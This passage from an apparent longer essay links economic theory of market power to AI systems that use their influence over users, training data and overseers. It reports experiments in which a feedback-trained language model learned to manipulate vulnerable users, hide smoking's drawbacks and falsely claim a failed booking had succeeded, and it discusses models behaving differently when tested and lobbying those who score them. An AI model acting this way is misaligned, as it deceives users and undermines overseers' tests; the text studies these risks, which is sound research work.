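More recent experiments have trained language models on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each batch, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process.

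Harmful behaviour appeared within a few repetitions. The model encouraged simulated users to take drugs or commit violence when they wanted encouragement, and it strongly agreed with users who had extreme political opinions. These results are alarming, but a model that learns what someone already wants to hear still takes that person's wishes as given, so it is a price taker with a bad objective.

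In two other situations, the model could change what users did. In one, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In the other, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

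The advice about smoking is the clearest case of a trained model acting as a price setter, because its reward depended on changing the user's decision. The free-rider argument may explain why training didn't prevent this. The persuasion and the user's later satisfaction are part of the same rated conversation, so the same model bears any loss from persuading the user and receives the benefit. The experiment couldn't show whether a model would also try to shape users for the sake of later rounds of training, because each new conversation started from its own prepared situation.

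Williams and colleagues call the smoking set-up unrealistic because it assumes that harmful choices reliably make people happier in the short run, but they argue that a few such users may be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. In the therapy-like conversations, they made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The clues were fairly obvious, because the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Still, the result shows that a large majority of sensible users doesn't necessarily protect the rest, because the model can treat each person differently.

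Training can also make a model better at influencing others when influence is the stated aim. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with three billion parameters to persuade another language model. The trained model became about as persuasive as some larger models, though less persuasive than frontier models. Its skill carried over to two models it hadn't encountered in training, so it had learned more than how to exploit the quirks of one listener. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would use its influence without a reward for doing so.

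Competition between AI developers may not restrain this kind of influence the way it restrains withholding. A seller that withholds raises the price for its rivals too, whereas a model that wins over a customer takes that customer from its rivals, so selection on relative success can reward influence. Demski similarly argues that evolution favours a gene that reduces its competitors' reproduction as much as one that helps its own carriers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) connects competition for audiences with misaligned behaviour in language models.

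Competition can also change which users a model learns from. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns models whose users divide along political lines. If each model adapts to the people who choose it, the models could grow apart without any of them trying to change anyone's mind.

A model that has learned to manipulate can do so without planning to. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often the models justified whatever their training had rewarded. Like the sellers who drifted towards a cartel by trial and error, the models may have acquired a habit of exploiting their influence without calculating its effects.

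Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

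## Telling from behaviour whether an agent uses its influence

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect that a chatbot had learned to manipulate its users. A more direct test would check whether an agent's choices change when its influence changes. Economists have been developing such a test since the early 1980s to find out whether the sellers in an industry are competing, because they can rarely observe the sellers' costs.

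### Why one price and quantity are not enough

Suppose we know that demand is P = 120 − Q, and we see 40 units sold at $80. A monopolist with the marginal cost used so far, Q, would choose this output. But price takers with a marginal cost of 2Q would also produce 40 units, because their marginal cost reaches $80 there. Half of the monopolist's price is markup, while the price takers charge no markup.

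Watching demand rise doesn't help distinguish the monopolist from the high-cost price takers. If buyers become willing to pay $30 more for any quantity, so that P = 150 − Q, both the monopolist and the price takers sell 50 units at $100. Their prices and quantities still match after any such shift in demand, up or down. *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) shows that the same problem arises whenever demand and marginal cost are straight lines. The data show how steeply the price rises as sellers expand output, but not how much of that rise is cost and how much is markup.

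### Rotating the demand curve

Bresnahan's solution is to look for events that change the slope of the demand curve as well as its height. A change in the price of a substitute might do this by making buyers more willing to switch. Suppose buyers would still take 40 units at $80, but each extra unit now lowers the price by 50 cents instead of a dollar. The demand curve has rotated around the current outcome and become P = 100 − Q/2.

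The high-cost price takers stay at 40 units, because the price still equals their marginal cost. The monopolist expands to 50 units and the price falls to $75, because selling one more unit now reduces its revenue on the units it was already selling by only $20, instead of $40. If demand rotated around the competitive outcome of 60 units at $60, the price takers there would also keep their output the same.

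We can now work out the monopolist's conduct without knowing its costs. It sold 50 units at $100 when demand was P = 150 − Q, and 50 units at $75 when demand was P = 100 − Q/2. Its output, and so its marginal cost, was the same both times, so the $25 difference in price must come from the markup, which is θ × Q × the steepness of demand. The markup is 50θ dollars in the first case and 25θ dollars in the second, so θ is 1 and marginal cost is $50. Matsumura and Otani point out that this calculation works whenever two different demand conditions lead to the same output, because it gives two equations with two unknowns.

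Changing only the slope of demand doesn't distinguish a monopolist from price takers. Suppose the slope halves but the most that anyone would pay stays at $120. The monopolist moves from 40 units at $80 to 60 units at $90, but price takers with a marginal cost of 60 + Q/2 would make the same move, and would match the monopolist at every other slope. In 1982 Lawrence Lau published what economists long took to be the general condition for the test to work. Matsumura and Otani found a gap in his proof and replaced the condition. Under their condition, apart from one special form of demand, the test fails exactly when the available changes in demand affect only the slope or only the intercept.

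The table below shows what happens in our market when the slope halves around the current outcome and sellers count their full effect on the price.

| Sellers | θ | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 48 | 54.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 0.3% |
| Any number of price takers | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

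### Checking the method on the sugar trust

Researchers can check the method's answer in an industry whose costs are known. *Testing static oligopoly models* (Genesove and Mullin, 1998) uses sugar refining on the East Coast of the United States between 1890 and 1914. The Sugar Trust combined 18 firms in 1887 and owned 95% of the industry's capacity by 1892. Refiners needed about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined sugar, and a trade journal published the prices of both every week. Testimony and government audits put the other costs at about 26 cents per 100 pounds.

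Genesove and Mullin used these figures to calculate θ directly. They multiplied the markup, as a share of the price, by the percentage of sales that refiners would lose if the price rose by 1%. The average was about 0.10, the value expected from ten equal Cournot sellers. This is surprisingly low for an industry that averaged six firms, the largest of which had 63% of the market. Genesove and Mullin think the threat of new refineries or foreign imports probably held prices down.

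They then estimated θ as though they didn't know the costs. Demand for sugar changed every summer, when people used it to can fruit. With a straight-line demand curve, a 1% price increase reduced sales by about 2.2% for most of the year but only about 1% in the canning season. A monopolist with unchanged costs would have charged about $1.05 more per 100 pounds during the season. The actual price rose by about 8 cents, which implies a θ of about 0.04.

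The method correctly ruled out monopoly, but its estimate was less than half of the directly measured value. It couldn't rule out perfect competition until Genesove and Mullin treated two periods of price war separately. The estimate of the other costs was too high, at 39 cents instead of 26, because the method counted part of the markup as cost.

A rise in costs in 1897 provided another check. The Cuban Revolution cut off imports, and raw sugar cost 68 cents more than a year earlier, while the price of refined sugar rose by 70 cents. Under the straight-line demand estimates, a competitive industry would have passed on the whole increase, as this one did, but a monopolist would have raised its price by about 37 cents at most.

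This evidence doesn't show why the industry behaved so competitively. Since θ = λ/n, a low θ can mean that sellers have little influence or that they ignore the influence they have. If Genesove and Mullin are right that the threats of entry and imports restrained the trust, its restraint would have ended once those threats disappeared.

### Sellers who avoid moving

The rotation test estimates how much market power sellers use, based on how they respond to a change. *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power* (Corts, 1999) argued that this estimate can be badly wrong when the same sellers compete repeatedly.

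Suppose a cartel has agreed to charge $80 and never changes its price, because a change might look like cheating. When the demand curve rotates around the point of 40 units at $80, the cartel still charges $80. The test would give a θ of zero, although buyers are paying the monopoly price.

The test can also give wrong results for less rigid cartels. Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, explains that a cartel can raise its price only as long as no member would gain by cheating. This limit shifts as demand changes, and an estimate that leaves it out will typically understate market power. Puller corrects for this by comparing firms within the same period, when the limit affects them all equally. This requires data on each firm's output, and it assumes that the firms collude as profitably as the threat of cheating allows.

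Genesove and Mullin replied that economists should judge a method by its results, and that theirs had come close to the truth. But they noted that Corts expected large errors only when θ is large. It was small in the sugar industry, so their success is weak evidence that the method would detect a strong cartel.

### Comparing two explanations of rents

Instead of estimating θ, many newer studies compare how well two models of conduct explain the data. If the monopolist that sold 50 units at $100 and later at $75 were a price taker, its marginal cost at 50 units must have fallen from $100 to $75 when only demand had changed. The monopoly model is more plausible because it puts marginal cost at $50 both times. This comparison still depends on a rotation of demand, and it only ranks the two models, so both could be wrong.

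*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) applied this approach to rent-setting software, including the RealPage programs behind the lawsuits described earlier. Calder-Wang and Kim combined annual rents and occupancy from 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019 with hand-collected records of which management companies had adopted the software. By 2019 the data covered 7.2 million apartments, about a third of them in buildings that used the software.

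The software might raise rents by helping landlords respond faster to the market, or by setting the rents that maximise its clients' combined profit. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it, which supports the first explanation. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they had higher rents and more empty apartments, which fits either explanation.

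Calder-Wang and Kim also found that users of a program charged more and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. Faster responses alone should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern, so they formally compared models in ten cities.

This required an estimate of demand. If one typical building raised its rent by 1%, it would lose about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data did so, they would together lose only about 1.3%, because tenants would have fewer cheaper places to move to. A program that maximised its clients' combined profit would therefore recommend higher rents than one that maximised each client's profit separately. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out the costs implied by each of these two pricing models, and checked whether those costs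 were unrelated to factors that should affect only the markup.

Combined profit explained the rents better, both among RealPage's original clients and among clients of LRO, a competing program that RealPage bought in December 2017. There was no significant evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other before the purchase. The result for the merged group was also inconclusive, perhaps because RealPage kept running the two programs separately.

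Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each apartment in 2019. For the 4.2 million apartments they consider affected, that comes to $1.26 billion a year, though they report about $1.5 billion. They had no access to the algorithms and stress that they did not observe any act of coordination.

The size of the effect depends on the demand estimates, which have changed considerably between drafts. *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) used figures from an earlier draft, in which a building lost 4.8% of its tenants if it alone raised rent by 1%, and the buildings lost 1.9% if they all did.

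Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, put the effect at about 1.5% of rent, citing an earlier draft of the same study. They argue that landlords in this market would gain little from coordinating, because nearly full buildings cannot take in tenants who leave a more expensive one. They add that landlords who could see one another's occupancy might compete harder. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Their argument relies on a model of the market and mainly explains why the effect would be small. It doesn't show that the software maximised each landlord's profit separately.

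There may also be a third explanation. The preliminary draft *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) examines whether pooling landlords' information could have changed rents without any collusion. Comparing two models cannot rule out an explanation that neither includes.

### Why small influence is hard to detect

Economists have also disagreed about whether the original method works with linear demand and costs. Perloff and Shen argued in 2012 that it doesn't, but Matsumura and Otani (2023), in *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, found an error in their proof. The estimates in Matsumura and Otani's simulations became accurate when the samples were large enough.

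In practice, price setters are usually hard to tell from price takers. *Challenges in Statistically Rejecting the Perfect Competition Hypothesis Using Imperfect Competition Data* (Matsumura and Otani, 2023) shows that the number of observations needed grows with 1/θ², where θ is 1 for a monopolist and 1/N for N identical Cournot sellers. Distinguishing ten Cournot sellers from price takers therefore takes 100 times as many markets as distinguishing a monopolist, and distinguishing a hundred takes 10,000 times as many. In the paper's simulations, even 1,000 markets did not give an 80% chance of telling five Cournot sellers from price takers.

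Some published studies that failed to reject perfect competition used small samples, such as 25 markets in Canadian banking and 48 in French salmon. Their results are therefore weak evidence that sellers were price takers. A test can miss market power even with a large sample. A study of British electricity with 25,639 observations estimated θ at 0.01 and could not reject perfect competition, though direct cost data put θ at about 0.05.

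### The same test for an AI system

A developer can apply the rotation test to an AI system by changing how strongly the system's output affects what it is scored on, while leaving the data at its current output unchanged. The crowdfunding forecaster is a simple case because a forecast of 0.6 is accurate at any level of influence, ε. Raising ε rotates the relationship between forecast and outcome around that point. An honest forecaster stays at 0.6, but one that uses its influence to minimise its expected error raises its forecast from 0.6125 to 0.8 as ε rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

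A developer could test a video recommender by building two simulations that both reproduce today's viewing data under today's recommendations. In one, viewers' tastes barely respond when the recommendations change, and in the other they respond strongly. The developer would then continue training the recommender in each. If it only fits current tastes, today's recommendations should remain the best fit in both simulations. If it uses its influence, it should end up with different recommendations in the simulation where tastes respond strongly.

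When Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of an environment, cooperation fell sharply. This is good evidence that the learners had been using their influence over later rounds.

A developer can also test a finished language model by keeping the question and evidence the same and changing only what the model is told about its influence. For example, the developer could tell the model in one version that backers pay little attention to the forecast, and in another that they follow it closely. This shows whether an existing model uses its influence when told how much it has, while retraining shows whether the learning process produces a system that uses its influence.

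A developer can vary the system's influence at will and knows the score used in training, whereas an economist must usually wait for demand to rotate and may never learn the sellers' costs. But the trained system may have learned to pursue something other than that score, and not knowing its goal causes much the same difficulty as not knowing costs. For example, a recommender may show many cooking videos because viewers like them or because cooking fans are easy to predict.

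A system can change its behaviour without exploiting its influence. A system that repeatedly retrains on its latest data may start to swing back and forth when its influence grows, as the large cobweb seller did, while still treating the data as given. A chatbot that learns it is advising millions of people may become more careful about medical questions, which takes its influence into account but is hardly manipulation. The developer therefore needs to check whether the change improves the system's own score at the expense of accuracy or the user.

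An agent that would use its influence may also show no change in behaviour. When a campaign's natural chance of success is 50%, for example, such a forecaster stays honest until ε passes 0.5, so the developer would need to repeat the test with other campaigns. The system also has to know or learn that its influence has changed, since a monopolist would stay at 40 units if it hadn't noticed that demand had rotated.

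The main limit is that systems with little influence are hard to classify. In our market, halving the slope makes a hundred sellers that count their full effect produce only 0.2 units more, while price takers don't change their output. Similarly, for the forecaster, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.04 moves the forecast that minimises expected error only from 0.601 to 0.604. If the model's answers typically varied by two percentage points when the question was repeated, the developer would need more than 500 answers to each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

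It is therefore better to test a system when it has a lot of influence. A developer can do this in a simulation long before release, whereas an economist cannot give a wheat farmer the whole market to see what happens. But the result applies to the real world only if the system behaves the same way there.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If it uses all of its influence, including its influence over the testers, it has a reason to keep its answers the same so that the testers will trust and release it. The cartel similarly keeps its price at $80 to avoid a reaction from its members. A model that ignores its influence has no such reason to hide anything. A shift that benefits the model is therefore stronger evidence of using influence than steady answers are of ignoring it, especially if the model could tell that it was being tested.

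## Rules that make a large agent act as a price taker

If a large agent uses its influence, or if we can't tell whether it does, we may want a rule that makes it act as though it had none. Economists first worked on such rules in the 1930s, while debating whether socialist countries could set sensible prices without private firms. Some of the rules proposed since then change what the agent considers when it chooses. Others leave its calculations alone and try to ensure that it gains nothing from its influence.

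### Telling managers to take prices as given

The economist Oskar Lange proposed that a Central Planning Board announce the prices of materials and machines, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything left over. The managers of state-owned firms would then choose quantities. Lange knew that many of these firms would be large enough to move prices, so he said the board must impose price taking on managers "as an accounting rule" (quoted in Makowski and Ostroy, *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, 1992).

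In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1936) reduced the scheme to two instructions. Producers must make their output as cheaply as possible, and they must keep expanding it while the price is above marginal cost, treating the price as fixed. In the market with P = 120 − Q, a single state-owned firm with a marginal cost of Q would make 60 units, although it would earn $600 more by making 40. In *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1937) added that the rule doesn't rely on competition, so it still holds when a firm grows too large to be a natural price taker.

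Lange had at first told managers to produce the quantity at which average cost was lowest, with each industry expanding until the price fell to that cost. Lerner objected that this works only if an industry needs many plants. Suppose a plant's average cost is lowest at 40 units, and buyers would take 100 units at that cost. Two plants would make only 80 units, while three would make 120. Lerner's own rule works with any number of plants, but he accepted that it can require a firm to run at a loss. If a railway spends $1,000 a day on its track and $1 on each extra passenger, a $1 fare covers none of the cost of the track.

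A manager who follows the rule also has to ignore that producing less would raise the price. Suppose the board starts with a price of $60 and the only producer makes 40 units. Buyers want 60 units, so the board raises the price until the shortage disappears, at $80. If the board asks why the firm isn't expanding, the manager can claim that its marginal cost is 2Q, which is also $80 at 40 units. The board cannot refute this claim from price and output alone, for the same reason that those figures could not distinguish a monopolist from high-cost price takers, so the firm collects the monopolist's profit while appearing to obey. Makowski and Ostroy point out that the scheme assumes managers won't distort what they tell the board.

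### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek raised a different objection, which applies even if managers are loyal and capable. In *Socialist Calculation III* (1940), he asked what a manager should do on learning that the board was certain to raise a price. Lange's rule requires the manager to treat the price as constant, so the manager cannot stock up on steel the week before its price rises. But if managers may act on their forecasts, they can also profit from the board's delays, and it is unclear who should bear the loss when a forecast is wrong.

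A more careful rule would let managers forecast prices but forbid them to take into account their own effect on those prices. This is at least coherent, because a price taker can forecast perfectly. It would be very hard to enforce, though, since the board would have to know why a manager had chosen a quantity.

Hayek also argued that nobody knows the lowest possible cost in advance. In a competitive market, anyone who discovers a cheaper method can undercut the existing producers. If the board fixes the price, that person has to convince the board first. The board must therefore judge what a manager could have spent as well as what the manager did spend. It needs the same knowledge to expose a false claim about marginal cost. Hayek expected managers to care more about being able to justify their decisions than about being right.

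The board could remove the firm's influence by promising to keep the price at $60 for a year, whatever happened. Making 40 units would then earn $1,600 and making 60 would earn $1,800, so even a selfish manager would make 60. But if demand rose to P = 150 − Q during the year, buyers would want 90 units and the firm would still make only 60. Hayek thought that delays in changing prices would make such a system far inferior to a market. But a large firm can gain more by creating a shortage if the board responds to shortages faster.

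AI developers face a similar choice, because frequent retraining keeps a model's data current but also lets its outputs shape what it learns next.

### Paying for the whole effect

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey built on a vague suggestion of Lerner's and found a way to make honesty profitable for firms with market power. Makowski and Ostroy explain that schemes of this kind pay each participant its full contribution to everyone else, plus or minus a fixed sum. In our market, the board would pay the firm what its output is worth to buyers, which is $5,400 for 60 units. The firm would then do best by producing 60 units, even though it takes all of its influence into account.

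Buyers pay only $3,600 for those units at $60 each, so the board has to cover the other $1,800. It could charge the firm a fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on what the firm does or says. The board must also know how much buyers value the good.

This scheme gives the firm an objective under which full agency and price taking lead to the same output. It can also reward invention, which Lerner's rule may not. Makowski and Ostroy observe that a sole producer with constant unit costs earns no profit under Lerner's rule, no matter how valuable its product is, and give the example of Edwin Land, who invented the Polaroid camera.

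### The same rule inside a company

Large companies face the planning board's problem when one division supplies another. Hirshleifer (1956) argued in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* that the supplying division should charge the market price or, if there is no market, its marginal cost. Textbooks repeated this advice for nearly half a century, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004).

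Suppose one division of a company makes engines for $20 each, and another puts them into cars at no further cost and sells the cars in a market where P = 120 − Q. If the car division pays $20 an engine, it makes 50 cars, charges $70 for each, and earns the company $2,500. Headquarters wants the car division to be a partial agent that uses its influence over the price customers pay but takes the price of engines as given.

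This is hard to arrange because headquarters seldom knows the marginal cost of each product, as Baldenius explains in *Internal Pricing* (2008). It often relies on a figure from the supplying division, which has a reason to inflate it. If the engine division could name any figure, it would choose $70. The car division would then make only 25 cars and sell them at $95, and the company's total profit would fall to $1,875.

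Baldenius finds that companies often do better by letting the two divisions negotiate, even though a division that pays for an improvement has to share the benefit and may therefore invest too little. This is a bad sign for Lerner's rule, because headquarters struggles to learn what the rule requires it to know despite owning both divisions and designing their accounts.

A developer can give an AI system a similar instruction, for example by telling a recommender to serve viewers' current tastes without trying to change them. Instructions affect behaviour, as Fish and colleagues found with pricing. But the developer can see what the recommender shows but not why it shows it, so a system could steer viewers and still give a plausible account of their tastes.

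### Capping the price

A price cap works without the manager's cooperation. Suppose a regulator forbids our monopolist to charge more than $60. Selling more no longer lowers the price up to 60 units, because buyers would pay at least $60 for each of them. Each extra unit brings in the full $60, so the firm expands until its marginal cost reaches $60. The firm still takes full account of its effect on the price (λ = 1), but its output doesn't affect the price over this range.

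| Cap | Units supplied | Units buyers want | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 or more | 40 | 40 | $2,400 |
| $70 | 50 | 50 | $2,250 |
| $60 | 60 | 60 | $1,800 |
| $50 | 50 | 70 | $1,250 |
| $40 | 40 | 80 | $800 |

The firm makes 50 units under a cap of either $70 or $50, but for different reasons. At $70, it stops there because selling more would lower the price. At $50, it stops because another unit would cost more than $50 to make, even though buyers want 20 more. To set the cap at $60 on the first try, the regulator must know both demand and costs.

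Alternatively, the regulator could lower the cap step by step until a shortage appeared. A firm that understood this procedure could create the shortage early. At a cap of $75, buyers want 45 units, and the firm earns $2,362.50 by supplying them all. If it makes only 40, it earns $2,200 and leaves buyers 5 units short. If the regulator concludes that the cap is too low and returns it to $80, the firm has given up $162.50 once to avoid losing up to $600 in every later period.

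An AI developer might try to copy the cap by limiting the score a system can earn. The crowdfunding forecaster with an influence of 0.4 has an expected error of 0.24 if it honestly announces 0.6, and a slightly lower one if it announces 0.8. Suppose the developer gives no extra credit for an average error below 0.24. Every forecast from 0.6 up to certainty then earns full credit, because its expected error is 0.24 or less, so the forecaster neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. It has no particular reason to be honest, whereas the capped monopolist strictly prefers 60 units.

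The developer could get closer to the effect of a price cap by keeping a random sample of forecasts secret and scoring only those. Backers cannot react to a forecast they never see, so 0.6 becomes the single best forecast. The developer doesn't need to know how predictable the campaigns are, but must make sure the secret forecasts don't leak and the forecaster has no other way to affect the campaigns.

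In the earlier school example, a forecaster scored this way would report the student's 5% chance of graduating without help, and publishing that forecast would get the student help. These calculations assume an ideal forecaster, and a trained model might respond differently.

### Adding noise

The takeover example showed that noise can make individuals negligible, and a rule-maker can add noise deliberately. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) studies games in which each player's action has only a small effect on any other player's payoff. A coordinator asks the players for their preferences, works out how everyone should play, and privately recommends an action to each player. Players can ignore the advice or refuse to take part, but they cannot lie, because the paper assumes the coordinator can verify their reports.

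Even in such a game, a badly designed coordinator can give one player enormous influence. In an example from the paper, some people prefer the beach and others the mountains, but everyone also wants to go where the crowd goes. The coordinator sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. Suppose there are 500,000 beach lovers and 500,001 mountain lovers. If one mountain lover refuses to take part, the two groups are tied, so the coordinator sends everyone else to the mountains. The person who refused can then join them and get a payoff of about 10 instead of 5.

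Kearns and colleagues solve this by adding noise to the coordinator's calculation, so that the advice given to everyone else barely depends on any one player's report. They call the requirement joint differential privacy. Let S be any set of recommendations that the other players might receive. Whatever one player reports,

Pr(S, given this report) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S, given any other report) + δ.

Here ε and δ are small numbers that the coordinator chooses, and ε no longer stands for a forecaster's influence. If ε is 0.01 and δ is practically zero, a player who changes their report can raise the chance of an event from 20% to at most 20.2%.

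The paper then proves that if everyone else takes part and follows the advice, no player can expect to gain more than

η = ε + δ + α

by doing otherwise. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and α is the most that a player could gain by disobeying if the others' advice stayed the same. A player who takes part but disobeys gains at most α. One who refuses to take part also changes the advice that the others receive, but so slightly that this adds at most ε + δ. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.02, ignoring one's influence costs at most about 3% of the payoff scale.

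More noise reduces ε but makes the advice worse, which raises α. If each player's effect on any other is at most 1/n, the bound at the best noise level shrinks roughly as one over the fourth root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many players. The actual gain may be much smaller than the bound.

The method prevents a coordinator from magnifying a small player's influence, but it cannot reduce the influence a large player already has. Suppose random events add $10 to the price in our market or subtract $10 from it. The monopolist's best output is still 40 units, because each extra unit still lowers the expected price by a dollar. The formula's guarantee would hold for a sole producer only if the price hardly responded to its output, and such a price could not balance supply and demand.

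The guarantee is also weaker when agents act as a group. If a hundred copies of one model change their reports together, the formula applies once for each copy. With ε = 0.01, they could raise a 20% chance to as much as 54%.

A developer who sets a pass mark from the pooled results of thousands of models could use this method to limit each model's effect on the mark. It would do little to limit the influence of a model whose own answers are nearly all the evidence its overseers have. Both points extrapolate from theorems about players in games, and the paper doesn't test them on AI systems.

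### Breaking up a large agent

An authority that splits the monopolist into ten independent sellers gets an output of 57.1 units without knowing demand or costs. But it must know that the sellers choose independently, and firms with the same owners or copies of one model might not.

Splitting can also be wasteful. Suppose every seller has fixed costs of $50 per period. Going from one seller to ten increases the total benefit to buyers and sellers by about $392 before fixed costs, but the nine additional sellers cost $450. The authority does best with three sellers, which add $327 of benefit for $100 in extra fixed costs. A single firm that obeyed Lerner's rule would add $400 with no extra fixed costs. Lerner thought modern production favoured large plants, and he called it "reactionary" to insist on arrangements suited to small ones.

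AI may strengthen the forces against division. Hadfield and Koh argue that human organisations stay limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and need monitoring, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and share improvements across copies. They describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms operating across many industries. An authority that relied on division might then have to keep breaking up firms that had good reasons to merge.

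A limit on any one system's share of decisions would work much like a break-up. Its usefulness would depend on how the authority counted copies of the same model, since a thousand of them might each have a tiny share. The limit could also miss a small system that was pivotal, as the electricity supplier was. Hadfield and Koh suggest registering each AI agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for it. If the register also recorded which model each agent ran, an authority could add up the copies, but it would still have to judge how independently they behaved.

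### Markets designed for AI agents

Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents might need licences for work in areas such as law or finance, and that regulators could restrict these agents to approved platforms or protocols that allow monitoring. Such a platform could enforce a price cap or add noise to its calculations. The proposal is mostly a list of open questions, including whether governments or private bodies should issue the licences.

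Hadfield and Koh acknowledge several difficulties. Owners may be unable to foresee or control what their agents do, which makes it hard to hold the owners liable. Agents might also erase or falsify the records of their behaviour. Regulators cannot easily assess a model when its developer keeps the training process secret.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes putting the market inside the AI system. In the simpler of its two designs, small programs bid at each step for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the program that acted before it, then collects any reward its action produces and the next winner's bid. Programs are therefore paid for making later programs' actions more valuable, which should reduce the free riding that was a problem in Holland's classifier systems.

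Their second design divides the situation into many separate goods. A procedure finds prices at which the programs' demands add up to what is available, and gives each program the bundle it values most at those prices. This builds price taking into the allocation, much as Lange's board would have.

It also has a similar weakness, because the procedure relies on the valuations that the programs submit. A program that is the only serious buyer of a good could understate its value and pay less. Training rewards whatever makes a program richer, so it could favour such understatement without any program planning it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave the design of such institutions outside their scope. They also assume that the system can compute the prices, which they acknowledge is often intractable, and they have not yet worked out how to express standard reinforcement learning problems in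 this form.

### When the agent can influence the rule-maker

A cap of $60 costs our monopolist $600 per period, so the firm would spend up to that much to get the cap removed. The cap removes the firm's incentive to withhold output but doesn't change its objective, so the firm can still try to raise its profit by lobbying the regulator. Noise has the same limitation, because a participant who gains nothing by changing its report may still gain by persuading the coordinator to use less noise.

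Dividing the monopolist into independent sellers reduces this incentive as well as the original one. If a hundred independent sellers could persuade the authority to let them form a cartel, each would earn only about $6 more per period, so no seller acting alone would spend more than that on persuasion. But sellers that pool their efforts have the same incentive as the monopolist.

Changing the agent's objective can give better protection if the change covers the right channels. A manager who truly ignores the effect of output on the price has no reason to fake a shortage. But the same manager might still write to the board asking for a price of $70. If the board agreed, buyers would take 50 units, and the firm's profit would rise from $1,800 to $2,250. Lerner's rule covers the firm's influence through its output but not through letters. Likewise, a recommender that never tries to change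 its viewers' tastes could still try to change how its developers score it.

Developers can influence rule-makers too. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI companies may manipulate the information they give to regulators, as financial firms have tended to game stress tests. A regulator can partly protect itself by fixing a rule in advance and refusing to revise it, but it must then accept shortages when demand changes.
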